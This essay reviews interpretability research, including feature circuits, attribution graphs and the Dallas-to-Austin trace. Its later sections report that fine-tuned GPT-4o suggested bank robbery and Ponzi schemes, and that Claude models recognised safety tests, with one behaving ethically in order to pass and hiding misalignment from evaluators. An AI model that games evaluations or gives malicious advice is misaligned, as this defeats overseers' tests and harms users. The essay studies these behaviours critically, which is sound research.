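In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The teacher", and the reverse after "The teachers". The researchers trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer. They wrote each activation as the sum of its active features and the reconstruction error, and treated the error as one more part of the network, so the circuit could include whatever the features had missed.

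To find out which parts mattered, they used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A part's effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads "The teacher" but the part takes the value $a$ it has on "The teachers". Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they used attribution:

$$\hat{E}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}})$$

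This underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so for the reported circuits they used gradients at ten points between the two values. They estimated the effect of each connection similarly, then kept the parts and connections whose effects exceeded a threshold.

To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ carries, they replaced everything outside it with its average value. With $M$ as the whole model and $\varnothing$ as the model with every part averaged,

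$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance on new sentences, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison overstates how much the features explain, because some of the parts are error terms, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Performance fell severely without the error terms of the residual stream. The researchers also left the first layers out of the test, because parts there respond to particular words that may not recur in new sentences. Ablating only a few of a circuit's features destroyed the behaviour even with all the error terms in place, which is good evidence that the model uses those features.

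The circuit the researchers interpreted in detail was less complete. It concerns sentences that begin with phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and carry that information past it. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 parts remained, and that circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. The labelled circuit therefore covers about a fifth of the behaviour, and the circuits that cover most of it are larger.

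### Removing gender from a classifier

The same paper describes the classifier trained to predict professions from biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features behind its answers. They read the passages on which each feature was active and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. They then ablated those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

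| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score 50 per cent in the middle column. The researchers also used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those gave the same accuracy on profession but lower accuracy for the worst group (62.9 per cent). The human judgements had therefore predicted what the features did, at least in this task, which is a harder test than most labels get. But the experiment needed only the list of features, so it would have worked equally well if the researchers had known nothing about the connections.

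### Replacement models

Connections between autoencoder features are hard to describe because they usually pass through an MLP, whose nonlinear functions make the effect of one feature depend on all the others. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with autoencoders for attention outputs, so that on any given input the features' effects on one another add up.

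Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the values of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains their learned contributions to layer $\ell$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

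$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Substituting these predictions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Such figures depend heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts written for the tasks under study.

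A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values, so the output matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to it. Because the match is built in, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

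### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of one unit of that activity. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop there.

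Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the output, typically reducing the total number of nodes by a factor of ten. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand, for example by putting all those related to Texas together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

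Two scores measure how much the errors matter. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt along paths without errors. Suppose a single path runs from the prompt through features A and B to the output, and errors supply 20 per cent of the input to A, to B and to the output. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

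In a published example, where the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score fell much further, probably because ordinary transcoders produce longer paths. Pruning also lowers completeness. One graph for an acronym had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87 with light pruning, but 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70 with the default setting.

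Newer designs have brought modest gains. In tests on 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports improvements over a per-layer version of 0.04 in replacement score and 0.008 in completeness score. The design with the worst reconstruction in that comparison had the second-highest replacement score because it had more active features per token than the top-scoring design (452 versus 360), which gave influence more paths around the errors.

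Both scores describe influence inside the local replacement model, and count positive and negative connections alike. They do not measure how much of the original model's behaviour the graph explains, and they do not apply to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether those diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull features, such as ones that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

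### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It resembles the Kobe Bryant prompt, on which Templeton and colleagues could not test for a chain of steps because their features all came from one layer.

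In the graph for Dallas, features for the city activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name a capital. The Texas features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers then intervened in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the capital-naming group. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming group and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the capital-naming group, the model completed the sentence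 with something other than a capital.

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

This is much better evidence than a steering demonstration with a single feature, because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before intervening, and the graph predicted which intermediate features should change and which should not. The experiments do not show how much of the answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. In a joint replication later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found the same combination of an intermediate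 step and shortcuts in Gemma-2-2B.

Results like this are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On some prompts, errors hide everything of interest. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace what led the model to refuse.

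### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some checks on attribution graphs are easier to pass than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Because the attention weights are also fixed, a direct connection within that range is almost certain to appear as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether one feature affects a third through a second, as predicted. They also typically changed several features at once and reported the layer range that gave the largest effect. Effects on the model's output are more convincing, and Lindsey and colleagues treat them as the most important evidence.

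In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how later features changed. The graph's ranking of these effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the agreement probably comes from direct connections, where agreement was almost guaranteed. The team then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the gap grew at every further layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level and have substantial room to improve.

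Cross-layer transcoders may cause some of the mismatch. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the ordinary graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism.

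### Neurons again

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) raised doubts about whether transcoder features are better circuit components than the neurons they replaced. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through one extra trained matrix. Models built this way matched the original model's text predictions more closely than models built from transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on both measures, but they did not use the extra matrix. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

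Many of the transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. In 13 published transcoders, these copies typically made up around half of all feature activity in later layers. They were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. Even in a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

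Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that copy neurons scored just as well on their own, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that contributed most to later layers tended to be the least like neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that these long-range connections do not reflect the original computation.

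Their results do not rule out a role for transcoders. The comparison of responses covers only small changes, not ablations, and graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than those from one of the two families of transcoders tested. Transcoders also detected phrases that neurons did not. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers took the feature and the neuron that best detected it and looked at the text that activated them most strongly. The feature's text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the neuron's almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure whether the original model represents each phrase separately. According to them, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already shown that, in some settings, circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as those made of learned features.

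### Why the model attends to "Sally"

Attribution graphs show what information attention moves between words, but not why the model attends to one word over another, because they hold the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the output but does not explain the connection.

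Ameisen and colleagues add that the method would be no more informative on a two-layer attention-only model, where the older work on induction heads could explain the choice. They call this "a kind of regression", since the newer method explains less about the same behaviour in the same model.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of attention. The score that decides how strongly a head attends from one position to another is a product of the activations at the two positions. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

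$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \left(d_i^{\top} W d_j\right) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the feature values at the attending and attended positions, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The team lists the largest terms and records which heads carry each connection in the graph. They had to go back to autoencoders on the residual stream to keep the number of routes through the heads manageable, so connections through MLPs are no longer linear.

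On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that fetch the answer seem to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, mainly because features for first names at "Sally" matched features for titles at "Aunt". When the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle features in the input to 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts.

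The intervention supports the explanation for this prompt, but that explanation differs from the textbook one. A previous-token head attends to the preceding token whatever it is, whereas this account relies on names and titles and so gives no prediction for a repeated sequence of random tokens. In a second prompt, where "Aunt Mary" should lead to "Sue", the team found a match between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'", which is the textbook rule applied to one word. A large model may actually use such specific cues in addition to a general rule, or the features may be splitting a general rule into specific cases. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which is central to the textbook account, and don't claim that these heads play the same role elsewhere.

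The method also explains a head's score for one position but not how that position outscored the others. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the team showed that heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and that moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. They could only partly trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

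Others have since tried to make attention easier to analyse. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now supports graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which interpretable units replace attention as well as MLPs, and lists the pairs of features that make each unit attend where it does. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 retrained to attend to fewer tokens. In ten graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the ordinary model to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. This makes the retrained model easier to explain, but it does not explain the ordinary one. A 2026 conference paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still opens by saying that researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

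### One prompt or a general rule

In their joint replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The induction account, by contrast, is a rule that applies to every token.

| Question | Induction heads in a two-layer model | Labelled agreement circuit in Pythia-70M | Graph for the Dallas prompt |
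|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Yes, traced through the weights | Yes, in active features | Yes, in active features |
| Does the model use it? | Yes, from ablation | Yes, from ablation | Yes, from inhibiting and swapping groups |
| What does each part do? | A rule that covers any token | Labels from text and effects | Labels from text and effects, partly tested |
| How do the parts fit together? | Traced in the weights, tested by causal scrubbing | Estimated from gradients | Calculated in a replacement model, main steps tested in the original |
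| How much is left out? | 11 to 14 per cent, where copying helps | 79 per cent | Not measured for the published diagram |

The percentages in the last row come from different tests, so only their rough sizes are worth comparing. The comparison also favours induction heads because the table describes them in a tiny model. No study of induction heads in a large model has traced a chain of meanings like the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

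Ameisen and colleagues got closest to a general rule with addition. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong. They then recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and mapped the weights between features across the whole set. Most of those connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed a feature for numbers ending in 5.

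Addition is unusual because one can list every case. Listing them all exposed mistakes in labels that the researchers had written from ordinary text, such as describing a feature for "6 + 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusals. Even with every case listed, the account of how models add may depend on the method. Other researchers have presented evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. According to the joint replication, attribution graphs show tables of specific cases instead of this structure, because training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry.

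Features are often too specific to support a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. Marks and colleagues had similarly found several narrow induction features in Pythia that each recognised just one pattern, such as "A3 … A".

Averaging the connections over many prompts is one way to generalise, but features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Filtering these out by how often features occur together can also remove real connections in which one feature keeps another inactive. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes the more modest approach of grouping features by how they respond across related prompts, which at least tests whether a group made for one graph holds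 together on others. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether models plan rhymes in advance. They set two conditions beforehand: features for the planned word must be active before the model writes it, and those features must affect what it writes. Conditions like these apply to any prompt and can turn out not to hold.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attribute the difficulty to explaining a model through a substitute with a different structure. They divide the model's own weights into simple components that add up to the original, only a few of which are needed for any one input. During training, an adversary looks for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal does the most damage, and the method has to find components that withstand this test. They expect explanations that pass such a test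 to combine more reliably across inputs. The method treats attention layers the same way as MLPs, and often finds a single function spread over several heads. They also used it to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. So far they have applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

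## What researchers have claimed to explain with features

Whether the standard fell depends partly on what researchers wrote and partly on what readers took from it. Emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general, is useful for comparing the two. One team explained it with features, and others have built on that explanation.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

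In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on code with deliberate security holes. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report the same effect from wrong advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

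The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o graded the answers to 44 prompts. The behaviour and the inputs are therefore clear, unlike in many claims about features.

Wang and colleagues thought the effect was surprising because people describe the training and the result with unrelated concepts, such as "writing insecure code" and "being evil". They looked inside the model for a concept that connected the two, in four steps:

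1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activity rose, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
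4. They labelled the ten by looking at the texts on which each was most active, with help from a language model.

The ranking in the second step measures only association, so the steering test matters. The feature with the strongest effect ranked 10th, and none of the nine features above it made the final ten.

The team called feature 10 the "toxic persona". It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

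From this, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the training examples easier to predict. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model starts to behave badly in general.

The team also found some support that did not depend on an autoencoder. They rewarded another model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect answers. This model writes out its reasoning before answering, and after the training that reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

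The rise in feature 10 also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is less impressive for the nine misaligned models whose activations the team had used to rank the features. Models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because they played no part in the ranking. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. So a rise in the feature does not by itself produce the behaviour, unless perhaps the rise is large enough.

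### What the persona account leaves open

Wang and colleagues write in their title that persona features "control" emergent misalignment, but in the text they more cautiously call the features a plausible explanation of the mechanism.

"Control" could mean that an experimenter can use the features to turn misalignment up or down, which the steering results establish. It could also mean that the features drive misalignment in the fine-tuned models when nobody intervenes. Turning the features down in those models is less direct evidence for this. The team steered as strongly as it could while keeping the answers coherent, and that change may not match how much fine-tuning had raised the feature. A closer test would return the ten features to their original values in a misaligned model and measure how much misalignment remained, which would also show how much of the behaviour the features don't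 explain.

The account explains fairly well what the individual features do, since steering with different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The "sarcasm in fiction" feature, for example, had the strongest effect on satirical or absurd answers. This feature was also more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more of these answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

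Turning up the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which fits the proposed mechanism poorly. If fine-tuning strengthens a character because that character makes wrong advice more likely, the strongest such character should get more facts wrong. Giving bad advice may differ from getting facts wrong, and other features, such as the one for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. But the explanation seems to need several features working together, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

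Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the features interact with one another or with the rest of the model, and suggest that finding out may require work on circuits. They also describe their case as fairly easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, it was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to be among the most prominent changes.

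Because they ranked features by how much their activity rose, they could not have found any that fine-tuning weakened. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found some in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, as in GPT-4o, but it had also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

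Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to the features that steered misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the idea that models learn the personas from ordinary human writing. Showing that these stories are the source would require training a model without them.

The four-model study successfully replicates the steering results. It also describes the persona idea as a "leading mechanistic account", whereas Wang and colleagues had offered it as a plausible explanation and asked for more work on circuits. This is only one phrase, and "leading" does not mean proven, but nobody has traced the steps from the features to the output. The account would therefore not yet count as mechanistic under Zhao's definition, which requires a circuit.

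### Recognising a test

AI developers also use directions in activation space to interpret models' behaviour in safety tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) describes one case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey then subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

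Nanda and colleagues write that this revealed misalignment the tests had missed, which is a claim about what the model would have done if it had not recognised the tests. The experiment supports this claim if subtracting the direction removed the recognition and did little else. Otherwise, the intervention itself could have caused some of the 8 per cent. Researchers could check this by subtracting other directions of the same size, or by making the tests realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them. The figure could also be too low, since Nanda and colleagues say the steering only partly solved the problem.

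This explanation identifies only one thing that affected the model's behaviour. It doesn't describe how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its choice. But it was enough for the auditors, who needed to know whether they could trust a score of zero. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the case as an example of simple steering working better than more complex methods.

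### Translating activations into text

For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors used a method that replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn the text back into an activation:

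$$h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbaliser}}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat{h}$$

Reinforcement learning trains both to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Anyone can read the result, which is the main attraction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" because their outputs are still complex.

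The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. Suppose the verbaliser calls every French text "a letter in French". The reconstructor can learn to ignore "letter", so the reconstruction will be just as good when the text is a recipe. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, but readers are more likely to believe a false sentence than a doubtful label.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. They also checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with this tool did better than those without it.

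The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one of the case studies. Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The model refuses on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentions that the situation might be a test. But its translated activations include the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations showed recognition of a test more than 5 per cent of the time, though in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it.

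A blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that the translations showed the model recognising an evaluation on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The two figures would be closer if the verbaliser tended to write about tests whatever the input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these as cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Apart from the word "believed", this is a claim about what the activations contain, and they have the right kind of evidence for it. That evidence doesn't show that Claude refused to blackmail the engineer because it recognised the test, since the model might have refused anyway. Testing that would require an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

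The translations can also contain false statements, and they vary with the layer being read. The blog post therefore recommends that auditors look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means before reporting them. It also warns against training models to have harmless-looking translations, since a model might learn to produce them without changing its behaviour.

### Do papers claim more than their evidence supports?

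These are selected cases, and a few careful or careless phrases say little about a whole field. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure the problem. They use a scale from Judea Pearl's work on causation with three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses some requests:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports |
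|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | One can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have led to refusal on that prompt |

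Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, and had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the method and wording of each. For 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Most of these were one level too high, as when researchers ablate some parts of a model and call them "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. Of all the claims, 12.4 per cent were two levels too high, as when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a concept.

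Under these rules, saying that a feature "controls" a behaviour because steering with it works is also a claim one level too high, so the persona paper's title would count against it. But Joshi and colleagues write elsewhere in their own paper that steering establishes "behavioural control". "Control" has a weaker and a stronger sense, and the grading assumed the stronger one.

The overall percentage is therefore uncertain. It falls to 47.0% if one accepts conventional phrases such as "the circuit". When Claude Opus 4.5 regraded the same claims through an automated procedure, the figure was 41.9%. Seven language models graded the claims independently, and their agreement on the strength of the wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A cautious phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how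 readers could misunderstand papers and should not be cited as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable. One paper with overly strong wording reported results that several groups had replicated.

The comparison between types of paper is the most relevant to whether the turn to features lowered the standard. Papers that looked for circuits had the highest average share of overstated claims, at 64 per cent, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35 per cent. There were only 16 circuit papers and 7 applied ones, the sample was not random, and papers on sparse autoencoders were not grouped separately. Still, work on circuits, the older approach, does not seem to have been more careful in its wording.

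The older approach may still have better evidence. The study compares each claim with the method behind it, so a circuit paper with dozens of ablations can score badly for writing "the circuit", while a paper that reports only which texts activate a feature scores perfectly if it claims no more than that. If researchers moved from overstated claims about mechanisms to modest claims about labels, scores would improve even though the papers explained less. If more researchers had graded the evidence for each claim, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads, readers could judge the evidence separately from the wording.

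The pilot comes closest to a systematic survey of how interpretability papers word their claims, but it does not compare years. Its sample of 50 papers over six years, about eight per year, would also be small for that comparison. The case for a general decline therefore rests on selected examples.

### Is a catalogue of features a description?

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that the field was in danger of assuming, without proof, that models represent everything as directions in activation space and that every direction has a simple meaning. Researchers had good evidence that models represent many things this way, but neither assumption follows from that. A long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model only if both were true.

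One of his examples is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs that make it active would struggle to understand it. A language model could contain similar variables. A model might also follow a rule without representing it anywhere, just as a chess program could always move its knights correctly without having a feature for how knights move.

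Using a larger autoencoder to find more features can hide structure in the model. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large autoencoder might learn nine features instead, one for each combination. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it might learn 10,000 features instead of 200. The longer list would be accurate, but it would obscure the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately.

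Smith also pointed out that features can postpone an explanation. If someone asks how a model recognises Arabic, the answer "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how the model computes that feature. A feature that only checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet would be very different from one that is sensitive to grammar. He had also seen that context matters in his own work on small models. Several features in one circuit helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested narrower meanings.

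He was using sparse autoencoders himself and did not conclude that researchers should abandon them. His criticism applies to anyone who treats a catalogue of features as a complete description. He doubted that many researchers would defend that view if asked, but he thought research plans often relied on it, for example plans to list all of a model's features and check whether each one is safe.

Defenders of features can accept all of this and reply that features answer a different question. A circuit describes how a model produces an output, while a feature describes what the model represents, and it is reasonable to want to know what the model represents first. Bricken and colleagues presented features as a starting point for tracing circuits. Until researchers find the right parts, an account of how the parts fit together will be wrong or impossible to read. On this view, a set of features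 shouldn't be called incomplete for leaving out how the model produces an output, since it is meant to describe only what the model represents.

Some questions about behaviour are also questions about what the model represents. An auditor who asks whether Claude recognised a test, for example, does not need to know how it did so. With emergent misalignment, people mainly wanted to know why training on wrong car advice should affect answers about money. The idea of a shared persona explains this, along with results that a list of bad outputs would not have connected, such as the "bad boy" in o3-mini's reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that they quickly got hypotheses to test from the autoencoder and made faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

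This defence works best when authors state which question they are answering. But someone who says that a feature only describes what a model represents cannot also use it to explain why the model acted. Under the persona account, fine-tuning strengthens the features, and the features produce the misbehaviour. These claims go beyond what the model represents, so they need causal evidence. Wang and colleagues collected some of that evidence, but nobody has collected the rest yet.

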